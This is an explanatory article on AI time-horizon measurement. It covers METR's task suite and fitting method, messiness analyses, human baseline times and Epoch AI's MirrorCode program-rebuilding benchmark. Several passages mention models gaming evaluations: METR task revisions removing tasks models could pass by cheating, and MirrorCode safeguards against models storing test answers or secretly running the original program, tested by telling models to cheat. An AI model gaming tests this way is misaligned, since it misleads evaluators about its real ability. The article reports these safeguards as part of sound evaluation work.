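# Why AI models have longer task time horizons on some evaluation suites than on others

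## How a time horizon is calculated, and why suites can disagree

A time horizon expresses what an AI model can do in units of human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025, and different collections of tasks have since given very different answers. In a March 2026 note on the modelling assumptions behind its figures, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours. The next version, Opus 4.7, rebuilt a 16,000-line program almost perfectly in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a set of large programming tasks. Epoch AI believes the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. METR has not published a horizon for Opus 4.7, so this comparison is between successive versions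 of the model. But even two working weeks is nearly seven times 12 hours, and horizons on METR's tasks have taken four to seven months to double, so one new version does not plausibly account for the gap.

### From timed people to a curve

To calculate a time horizon, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as fast as they can, with broadly the same instructions and tools as the model. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline, and the task length is the geometric mean of the successful baselines. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because some people take several times longer than others, and the slowest times would dominate an ordinary average. In a January note on the limitations of time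 horizons, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

METR leaves out failed human baselines when it calculates how long a task takes. METR researcher David Rein explained why on the AXRP podcast (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*). A failure may only mean that METR picked someone who had never used the relevant tool, that the person got bored, or that the pay scheme made it worth giving up early and moving on to an easier task. Leaving out failures is sensible, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that it makes tasks look shorter than they are. The bias is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeed. When a task has no successful baseline, METR estimates how long it takes.

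Next, the model makes several independent attempts at each task (six in METR's current procedure). It works inside a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. Each attempt has a time limit and a limit on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A program then marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, such as the speed of an optimised script, METR sets the pass mark at a level meant to represent human performance.

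The last step turns these passes and failures into one number. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the predicted probability that the model completes a task, and t is the task length. The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The slope β is the amount by which the natural logarithm of the odds of success falls each time t doubles. For each model separately, a fitting program chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

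Take a model with h = 10 hours and β = 0.6 per doubling. Success at 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon lies 2.3 doublings below ten hours, at about two hours. It is five times shorter than the 50% horizon. (METR's own formula for the 80% horizon uses natural logarithms, in which the same slope has the value 0.87.) The rest of the curve looks like this:

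| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |
| 80 hours | 14% |

These values are realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.54 to 0.69 per doubling of task length.

A curve this shallow never rules out success on a very long task. With a horizon of 12 hours and the same slope, the predicted chance of success is about 16% on a task of two working weeks and 3% on one of 17 weeks. One finished project of that size therefore does not contradict a 12-hour horizon, though a high success rate over many such projects would. Because the curve has only two parameters, it cannot bend separately at its two ends, so, as METR notes, better results on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

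A time horizon is based on how long people take to do the tasks, not how long the model works. When a model completes a task, it is usually several times faster than those people.

### What the curve takes for granted

The formula uses only the length of a task, so it assumes that longer tasks are harder for the model and that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty.

In item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, the analyst estimates the difficulty of each question from the answers, so a question that few people get right counts as hard. Kwa and colleagues use nearly the same equation but make a stronger assumption. They fix the difficulty of each task in advance, as the logarithm of the human time. This lets them report a result in hours instead of an abstract ability score. But if a five-minute task is very hard for models, the formula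 still gives it the same difficulty as any other five-minute task, so the models' failures on it count as unexpected and lower the curve.

Many tasks are easier or harder for models than their length predicts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its current figures, reports results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that are between 90 minutes and three hours long. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, it would have passed each task roughly half the time. After Kwa and colleagues subtracted the success that length predicts, what was left still correlated at 0.38 on average between pairs of models. Something other than length therefore makes particular tasks easy or hard for models in general.

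On average, though, the assumption holds reasonably well on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that success averaged over all models falls with the logarithm of task length, with an R² of 0.83. But it does not fall evenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, estimating the shape of the relation between human time and difficulty from the data. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. On their fit, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

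Uneven results across task lengths can also skew the fitted horizon. The online essay *How to game the METR plot* discusses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed close to 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and none at tasks of two to four hours. Its fitted 50% horizon was 59 minutes, because its failures on the longer tasks pulled the whole curve down. The samples behind those percentages were small, so this result is stronger evidence of the fit's fragility than of the model's ability.

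Outside METR's tasks, the link between length and difficulty can be weaker still, or absent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which models operate ordinary computer programs, includes estimates of how long a skilled user would need for each task. Of the tasks longer than two hours, 76% were hard for the models, but so were 44% of the tasks under 30 minutes. SWE-Lancer is a collection of freelance software jobs with the prices clients paid for them, which should roughly reflect hours of work. OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. METR's January note lists this as a case to which time horizons do not apply, and its author does not know why.

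A horizon therefore depends on both the model and the suite. Suppose that every task in suite B is as hard for a model as a task eight times as long in suite A, perhaps because B requires the model to read a cluttered screen, which takes people no extra time. A model with a ten-hour horizon on A will then have a 75-minute horizon on B, even though the model and formula are the same and the baselines are equally careful. Conversely, a suite of work that is slow for people but easy for models, such as typing out large amounts of routine code, will produce long horizons.

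Time horizons also depend on who supplies the human baselines. METR's baseliners are new to the project they work on. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing one small bug in METR's own code, the maintainer took 5 minutes and an outside contractor took 81. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human completion times from model results, argues more generally that timing people directly ties every benchmark to its own human study, and that difficulty calibrated on one benchmark does not carry over to the next.

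### Three properties inside "well specified"

The most common explanation for long horizons on some suites is that their tasks are well specified and checkable. That description combines three properties that could affect a model in quite different ways. METR lists the absence of each as a separate "messiness" factor, its term for a feature of real work that clean test tasks mostly lack.

One property is a complete statement of the goal. A request for the number of days in March 2022 is complete, but a request to make a program faster without using too much memory is not, unless it explains how the scorer will weigh speed against memory. When the statement is complete, the model doesn't have to work out what is wanted, which can be much of the difficulty in ordinary jobs. Rein mentions a colleague who would call almost none of METR's tasks messy, partly because the instructions specify what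 to do.

Automatic scoring is different from feedback during the task, which is whatever the model can check while it still has time to change course, such as tests it can run, error messages, or a reference program whose output it can compare with its own. Good feedback turns a long task into a series of short repairs, because the model can fix an early mistake before it spoils hours of later work. Kwa and colleagues saw models struggle when they had no easy way to check a solution. In two of the task groups that were hardest for their length, models had to guess a hidden function and had to limit how often they tested it. A program scored those tasks automatically, but that evidently wasn't enough for the models to do well.

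The remaining property, automatic scoring, affects which answers count as successes. By itself it doesn't help the model during the attempt, since the scoring program may stay hidden until the end. A program checks only what its author thought to check, while an expert reader may also object to unreadable code or a missing explanation. METR reports that models' measured performance drops substantially when scoring is holistic instead of algorithmic. The work being scored may be exactly the same in both cases.

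Full task specifications, automatic scoring and feedback often occur together, but they need not. An exam question can be fully specified and automatically scored while giving no feedback during the attempt. A web designer can see the effect of each change by reloading the page, even though the final judgement depends on the client's taste. If feedback lengthens horizons, giving a model good tests should help it with messy work too. If the effect comes mostly from lenient automatic scoring, the long horizons are partly an artefact of how the tasks are scored.

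### Two kinds of training overlap

The rival explanation is that models do well on tasks that resemble their training. A model may have memorised the solution, for instance because the answer was on a public website when the developer collected training text, or it may have practised on many similar problems without seeing this one. A score based on memorisation should drop sharply on new tasks of the same type, whereas a score based on practice should drop only when the type of work changes. Practice builds real skill, so a horizon based on it is still valid, though it may apply only to a narrow range of work.

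Opus 4.6 improved sharply on a few publicly available machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. They were optimisation tasks, and METR observed that the model seemed to do particularly well on optimisation tasks in general. The improvement therefore looks more like the result of practice on similar tasks than recall of these ones, although Anthropic's assurance and METR's simple checks are not enough to be sure.

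Much of the practice comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts a problem, often many times. A program checks each answer by comparing it with a known result in mathematics or by running tests on code. Training then adjusts the model so that whatever led to correct answers becomes more likely. The model needs only a problem and a reliable checker, not a worked solution. No person has to read the attempts, so a developer can repeat this on an enormous number of problems.

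The two explanations are hard to separate here. Any task that a program can grade can also serve as an RLVR exercise, as METR's January note says, and developers train their models heavily on such exercises. An automatically scored evaluation task therefore resembles a training exercise, whether or not any developer uses it as one. Models will tend to have had the most practice for suites with precise, machine-checked tasks, so both explanations predict long horizons on those suites.

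Three other possible causes have less to do with what the model is good at. Tasks made of separable parts can take a person a long time without being hard to keep track of as a whole, which is why METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Larger token budgets let a model work for longer before it is cut off. Rein put METR's limit at roughly 8 million tokens in September 2025, while Epoch AI now allows 10 billion per attempt for its *MirrorCode* leaderboard. Errors in task length also directly affect the horizon, and they can be large. By METR's analysis, one baseline in five is off by more than a factor of about three, and one estimate in five by more than a factor of four.

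## METR's original suite of software and research tasks

The best-known time horizons all come from one suite, which METR assembled for its March 2025 paper and enlarged in January 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the chart of these horizons became so influential that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longest horizon. The suite covers a wider range of work than *MirrorCode*, but its tasks are still much tidier than most of what people do in their jobs.

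### From file names to research engineering

The original version had 170 tasks, nearly all from three sources.

SWAA, short for Software Atomic Actions, has 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. One task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password: credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py or launcher_win.exe. Others are to fill in a missing word of code or do a simple sum. METR wrote SWAA because its other tasks take people at least about a minute, which is too long to measure what GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's models from 2019 and 2020, could do. Every model since GPT-4 has answered nearly all SWAA questions correctly, so SWAA now matters mainly for the early part of the trend.

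HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributed 97 tasks, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. In one task, which takes people 56 minutes, the model must write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. The instructions usually range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. The model also gets any code, data and documentation it needs, and it can do all the work by typing commands.

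Some HCAST tasks are specified in far more detail. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus describes one that requires the model to match payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and people took 23 hours 37 minutes on average to complete the task. So a task can be precisely specified and still take people about three working days.

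RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. In one, the model receives a script that trains a language model further on new data, and must make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. The score depends on how long the script takes to process 1,000 examples. METR gave people a fixed eight hours for each task and told them to get the best score they could. A model passes a task if it matches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

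As the tasks get longer, the kind of work changes from quiz questions to programming to open-ended optimisation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of SWAA, 58% of HCAST and 4% of RE-Bench. OpenAI's o3, released about two months later, did only slightly better on HCAST, at 65%, but reached 40% on RE-Bench. For a model with o3's horizon of 110 minutes, a curve with a typical slope predicts about 22% on eight-hour tasks like those in RE-Bench. RE-Bench's seven tasks are too few to prove much, but the result fits the strength in optimisation that METR later noticed in Opus 4.6.

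### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and changed 53. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring programs, or tasks that a model could easily pass by cheating. METR was right to fix these problems, but doing so also made the suite cleaner.

The revision changed some horizons considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also switched evaluation software, but its checks suggest that this had little effect. Since one model's horizon can differ by a factor of two between versions of the same suite, a twofold difference between unrelated suites needs no special explanation.

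METR's estimates on the revised suite include these:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
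| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The values down to Opus 4.5 date from January. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

### Why the suite ran out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually passes. By early 2026, METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones.

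Because the best models failed so few tasks, single tasks began to have a large effect on their estimates. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but 26 of those lengths are estimates. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models were close to passing everything in it. When METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is therefore the limit of what the suite can measure, and the model's actual horizon could be well above it.

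Longer tasks are expensive to make. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to attempt it. Since people often fail METR's long tasks, one successful baseline could easily require several attempts.

Long projects are also difficult to fit into METR's format. Kwa and colleagues point out that success on realistic, difficult tasks is often too complicated for a program to judge. Most months-long projects require collaboration, as METR observes in its January note, but every task in the suite is self-contained. So a month-long task that followed the suite's rules would be less typical of month-long work than a one-hour task is of one-hour work. METR's November 2026 update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's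 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Do models do worse on messier tasks?

To test this, Kwa and colleagues had two contractors and a researcher mark each of 16 messiness factors as present or absent in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present.

Only two of the 16 factors are about an incomplete statement of the goal. One applies when the model lacks information about the scoring that would affect its decisions. The other applies when a solution could meet every written condition and still be useless, such as a small language model that takes a minute to produce each token. Two more factors are a lack of feedback during the task and scoring that is not fully automatic. The remaining twelve cover difficulties such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes, opponents, surroundings that change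 on their own, and the need to coordinate several things at once.

Kwa and colleagues compared the models' actual success on each task with the success predicted from the task's length. On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness lowered average success by about 8.1%. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

Differences in messiness could in principle produce a gap as large as the one between 12 hours and two working weeks. The paper defines the gap between actual and predicted success both as a plain difference and as a share of predicted success, so the 8.1% could mean either. Suppose a model would pass half of its attempts at a clean task, and its curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. Depending on which definition is meant, one point of messiness then has the same effect as making the task 1.2 to 1.5 times longer, and five points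 have the same effect as making it roughly 3 to 13 times longer.

That calculation assumes that messiness causes the lower success, which the experiment doesn't establish. METR chose factors that it already expected to cause trouble for models, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of unclear specification from the effects of the other messiness factors. A task with a clear goal can still get a high messiness score because mistakes are irreversible and an opponent exploits them. Because a program scores every task in the suite, the comparison gives almost no information about the effect of automatic scoring.

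The gap between the messier and cleaner halves of the suite did not grow over time. On tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues also found no plateau in the messier half. Within the suite, messiness lowers success rates but doesn't visibly slow their improvement. However, the suite covers only the cleaner end of the scale. Its tasks average 3.2 for messiness and none scores above 8, while METR thinks that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

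Kwa and colleagues also made one task messier on purpose. In the original version, the model had to search a folder of papers for a fact in "the AR report". In the messier version, they gave the files and folders meaningless names and told the model only that the answer was somewhere in the folder. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. The vaguer instructions led it to search more widely.

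This is only one task and one model, but it shows that a change can slow people down without making the work harder for a model. The effect of messiness therefore depends on the kind of mess in a task, which can't be seen from the total score.

### Contractors and maintainers

In the other relevant experiment, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues, or requests for changes, from METR's own code and split one of them in two. They recorded how long the maintainers, who knew the code, took to resolve them. They also gave issues to three models and to outside contractors from the pool that METR uses for its baselines. The issues were not public, so the models could not have memorised the solutions, and METR didn't select for issues that a program could check. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work, from 0 for a change that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for one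 they could accept as it was.

Four of the resulting tasks have times for both groups:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 0.875 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
| Part of the issue that METR split | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slight variant) | 1 | 0.85 |
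| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0 |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. The lowest ratio is for the statistical procedure task. The contractor's solution to it still needed changes after 113 minutes, so the true ratio is probably higher.

Kwa and colleagues concluded that the contractors' times predict the models' success better than the maintainers' times do. A rough calculation for o1, whose horizon METR put at 39 minutes, is consistent with this. With a slope of 0.6, o1's average success rate across the four tasks should be 80% if the maintainers' times are the task lengths, and 33% if the contractors' times are. Its actual average score was 0.43. This comparison is not conclusive, because a quality score is not quite the same as a success rate, and there were only four tasks, with nearly all-or-nothing results. But the maintainers'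 times are clearly a poor guide, since the comments in ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and the models failed in all of about 30 attempts.

The maintainers had context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description. The contractors and the models both lacked it. Contractors often didn't know the tools that the code used, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger body of code around the problem.

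The issues were private and people graded the solutions, yet the models did about as well as their horizons on METR's ordinary tasks would predict. If those horizons came mostly from memorised answers or lenient automatic scoring, the models should have done much worse. Because there were so few issues, this is modest evidence against both explanations for METR's own suite.

The experiment cannot show a trend, because it used only three models, all from 2024. If contractors took ten times as long as maintainers on tasks of every length, using the maintainers' times would divide every horizon by ten and leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would change only if the ratio varied with task length.

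### A clean suite between *MirrorCode* and ordinary work

METR describes the tasks in its suite as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. People still sometimes treat models' horizons on the suite as a measure of broad ability and contrast them with results on narrow, well-specified tasks.

Automatic scoring makes it practical to run an evaluation of about 1,000 attempts. It also limits METR to tasks whose answers can be given in a fixed format, which Kwa and colleagues say tends to make the tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. They list four other differences from real work. None of the tasks involves working or competing with other autonomous agents, few require the model to ration a scarce resource, few penalise a single mistake, and the environment seldom changes unless the model changes it. Ramez Naam, in *The Most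 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that benchmarks in general are biased towards cut-and-dried tasks because they have to be scored mechanically.

*MirrorCode*'s tasks are even cleaner than those in METR's suite. The model has to rebuild an existing program, so the original program's behaviour defines what is correct, and the model can compare its own output with the original's. METR's suite includes the hidden-function tasks, which the model can't check as easily. Ordinary jobs can be much messier than either suite, since someone may have to find out what a client wants, persuade a colleague to help, and decide when the result is good enough.

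METR and Epoch AI both score their tasks automatically, so automatic scoring alone can't explain why models appear to have longer horizons on *MirrorCode*. Better feedback during the task, a more complete statement of the goal, or more practice on similar work could explain it. Automatic scoring more plausibly explains the gap between either suite and ordinary work.

### Witkin's objection and the newcomer's horizon

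Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too contrived for its time horizons to be very informative about real jobs. He relies largely on METR's own findings, including a messiness analysis in which no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He thinks this should have been METR's main result because the messier tasks are more realistic.

His point about realism is sound, but the 30% figure overstates it. The figure appears to cover messy tasks of every length, and Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks also tend to be longer, so part of the low success rate comes from length. On messier tasks under an hour, success had risen by 40 percentage points by May 2025, so it had reached at least 40%.

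Witkin also asks whether models had trained on some of the tasks. Public solutions exist for 64 tasks, about a third of the full HCAST collection. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks in the original suite. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions and another ten were public without solutions. METR keeps most of its tasks private to prevent training on them, but this protection is incomplete. These figures don't show that models memorised the answers, and the results on METR's private code suggest that memorisation was not the main reason for the models' success.

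Witkin also argues that if a task takes a slow contractor five hours but a specialist only one, calling it a five-hour task exaggerates how much skilled labour the model can replace. METR did not comment before his article appeared, but on its tracker it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor with little context could complete in two hours. It also says that its task lengths probably overestimate how long experts would need in their daily work.

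So the two sides largely agree about the facts. METR interprets a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a capable newcomer's time. Dividing that by 5 to 18 would give 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time, but this range is probably too low. METR designed its suite to need little context, whereas the issues from its own code needed a lot, so knowing the project should help less on the suite.

The low-context reading resolves the objection about whose time METR measures, but not the one about realism. Newcomers also get vague requests, depend on other people and make mistakes they can't undo. METR separately acknowledges that its tasks are much cleaner than real economically valuable work.

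Witkin also argues that the errors could distort the trend. He expects specialists to save the most time on long tasks, which would shorten the longest horizons and lengthen the doubling time. The limited evidence available suggests the opposite. In the code experiment, the contractors' disadvantage was greatest on the five-minute tasks. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes, using time estimates for engineers who already knew the code. Those horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks, partly because the estimates for the easiest fixes were far below the time newcomers would need.

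## MirrorCode: rebuilding whole programs from their behaviour

METR ran out of long tasks because writing them and timing people on them is expensive. *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR's help and funding, avoids much of the writing by basing its tasks on existing software. The model has to write a program that behaves exactly like the original without seeing the original's source code.

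Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who led most of the work, explained the idea in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast transcript. He wanted a kind of task that he could keep making harder without changing the set-up. Programs suit this because they range from ten lines of code to tens of millions in the largest software projects.

### What the model can see

The model can read the original program's documentation and run the program on any input to see the output, but it can't open the program to see how it works. It also gets example tests that show which features the new version must reproduce. It can score its code on these tests any number of times without ending the attempt.

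Suppose the original program sorts names and the documentation doesn't mention accented letters. The model can give the program a list containing "Émile" and "Eric", see which comes first, and write its own version to match.

The model has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or download code libraries that would do part of the work. According to Epoch AI, each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests. Some come from the original project, some use real-world data, and Epoch AI produced others with a language model's help. The new program's text output, including error messages, must match the original's exactly. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the model, and it solves a task only if its program passes all of them.

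The hidden tests stop a model from storing the right answer to every test. Epoch AI also scores the code on a separate system that doesn't have the original program, so a model can't pass by secretly running it. As a further check, Epoch AI told models to cheat if they could, and none succeeded with the current set-up.

*MirrorCode* has 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters for programming languages, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. Models rebuild them in up to six programming languages. Epoch AI has published 22 of the programs, which make 132 tasks across six languages, and keeps the other three private.

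Epoch AI groups the programs into small, medium and large, but the number of lines in the original can be a poor guide to the work of rebuilding it. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) lists qsv_select at 87,000 lines, although it only selects and reorders the columns of a table. Gotree does far more but has only 16,000 lines.

### Gotree in 14 hours

Gotree is a toolkit with more than 40 commands for working with phylogenetic trees, the branching diagrams biologists use to show how species are related. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which is 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. At $50 an hour, the minimum METR pays for human baselines, that work would cost $4,000 to $34,000.

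The 14 hours are the model's working time, not human time, so they aren't comparable with METR's 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6.

No model has solved gotree under *MirrorCode*'s rule. Epoch AI explains in a footnote that the best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Treating gotree as a success is still reasonable, since most clients would accept a program with one such fault and ask for a correction. But it would count as a failure in a horizon calculated with the strict pass mark.

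According to the results that Clark quotes, Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, at costs of $100 to $400, so the success with gotree was not a single lucky attempt.

### From 12 hours to several weeks

METR hasn't published a horizon for Opus 4.7, so Opus 4.6 allows a fairer comparison. In April 2026, Epoch AI and METR reported in *MirrorCode: Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks*, which gives preliminary results, that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt gotree, the same 16,000-line toolkit. Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's suite was about 12 hours. If rebuilding gotree would take a person 80 to 680 hours, the task is about 7 to 57 times as long as that horizon.

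This is not a ratio between two horizons, because calculating a horizon for *MirrorCode* would require success rates on many programs of different lengths, and Gotree is only one program. Rebuilding it repeatedly in several languages shows that the success is reliable, but it doesn't show that models would succeed on other programs that take people as long. Gotree may be easy for its length, as some of METR's tasks are.

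The human time is also uncertain. Adamczewski said on the podcast, recorded before the full release, that *MirrorCode*'s human times were guesses without data behind them. One of his examples was the standard program for making web pages from CommonMark, a precisely defined version of the text-formatting notation Markdown. The program has about 16,000 lines of C. He guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to rebuild it, and called this estimate "extremely speculative".

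Still, an inaccurate time estimate is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For gotree to be a 12-hour task, even Epoch AI's lowest estimate would have to be nearly seven times too high, and METR's estimates are rarely that far off.

The range "7 to 57 times" is very imprecise, because METR's figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon is 66 hours and gotree takes 80, gotree is only about 1.2 times as long as the horizon. If the horizon is 5 hours and gotree takes 680, it is 136 times as long. Neither extreme is likely.

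### Which programs models still fail to rebuild

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full benchmark in June 2026. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%. GPT-5.5 scored 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and solved only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

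The Decoder also reports that all the models reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates identification codes, while none solved a large one. A time horizon is meant to summarise how success falls as tasks get longer, as it does here. However, the 56% can't be converted into a horizon because it is an average over all the programs, so adding more small programs would raise it without any change in the model.

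Small programs have a large effect on these scores because they make up 10 of the 25 programs, or 40%. If every program counts equally, Opus 4.7 could have earned at most 40 of its 56 percentage points from them, so it must have solved at least 27% of its tasks on the 15 medium and large programs. On the same assumption, Gemini's 32% means that it didn't solve every small program every time.

Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard leaves out the small programs, and differs from the June results in several other ways:

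| | June 2026 results | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | 15 medium and large |
| Languages | Six for small and medium programs | Two, usually Go and Ada |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except for large programs | 10 billion |
| Time per attempt | No limit | 7 days |

A newer model could therefore score below 56% on the leaderboard and still be better than Opus 4.7 was in June.

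Across all models and languages, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect attempt. Four more had an attempt that passed over 99% of the tests, and gotree must be one of them. No attempt at the remaining four reached 99%. Models had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code. They also struggled with giac_subset, which is a mathematics package, and mailauth, which checks whether emails are genuine.

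The accounts differ on how large a program models can rebuild. Clark quotes the *MirrorCode* paper as reporting that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. Adamczewski had described pkl as one of the hardest tasks. The Decoder, however, reports no success on any large program. Clark and The Decoder can both be right if Epoch AI classes pkl as medium rather than large, or if the rebuilt version was only nearly perfect, as with gotree.

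Failed attempts usually pass at least 90% of the tests, according to The Decoder. The strict pass mark matters most for big programs, because a program with thousands of distinct behaviours gives a model thousands of chances to make a small mistake, even if its version is mostly right. A lower pass mark would probably lengthen the horizon on *MirrorCode*, though the four programs that never reached 99% would still count as failures.

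### Large budgets and constant feedback

Epoch AI says many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 a task. One attempt at a large *MirrorCode* program cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days without human help. The leaderboard now limits attempts to seven days, which would stop one like this less than halfway through.

Models can work for this long because of compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the work with a summary when the model is about to run out of room for more text. Adamczewski said the best models used hundreds of millions of tokens, or even a billion, per attempt at the hardest programs. A model that needed that many would have failed under METR's September 2025 limit of about 8 million.

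More tokens help only if the model can identify what still needs fixing. Adamczewski thinks the precise specification provides this information, because the models "sort of know where they're at" in their progress. The score on the visible tests shows how much still fails, and the model can get the right answer from the original program for any case those tests miss.

Unlimited testing may be an important reason *MirrorCode* is easier than METR's hidden-function tasks, in which the model also has to work out unknown behaviour but must limit its tests.

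*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is more similar to *MirrorCode*, but its results are very different. It gave models a program and its documentation and asked them to write code with the same behaviour. None of the nine models fully solved any task, and the best one passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks.

Yang and colleagues gave the models only the program and its documentation, whereas *MirrorCode* also provides example tests. Documentation seldom covers everything a program does, and a model that overlooks a feature won't try it. Example tests can reveal that the new program needs the feature, as well as catch mistakes.

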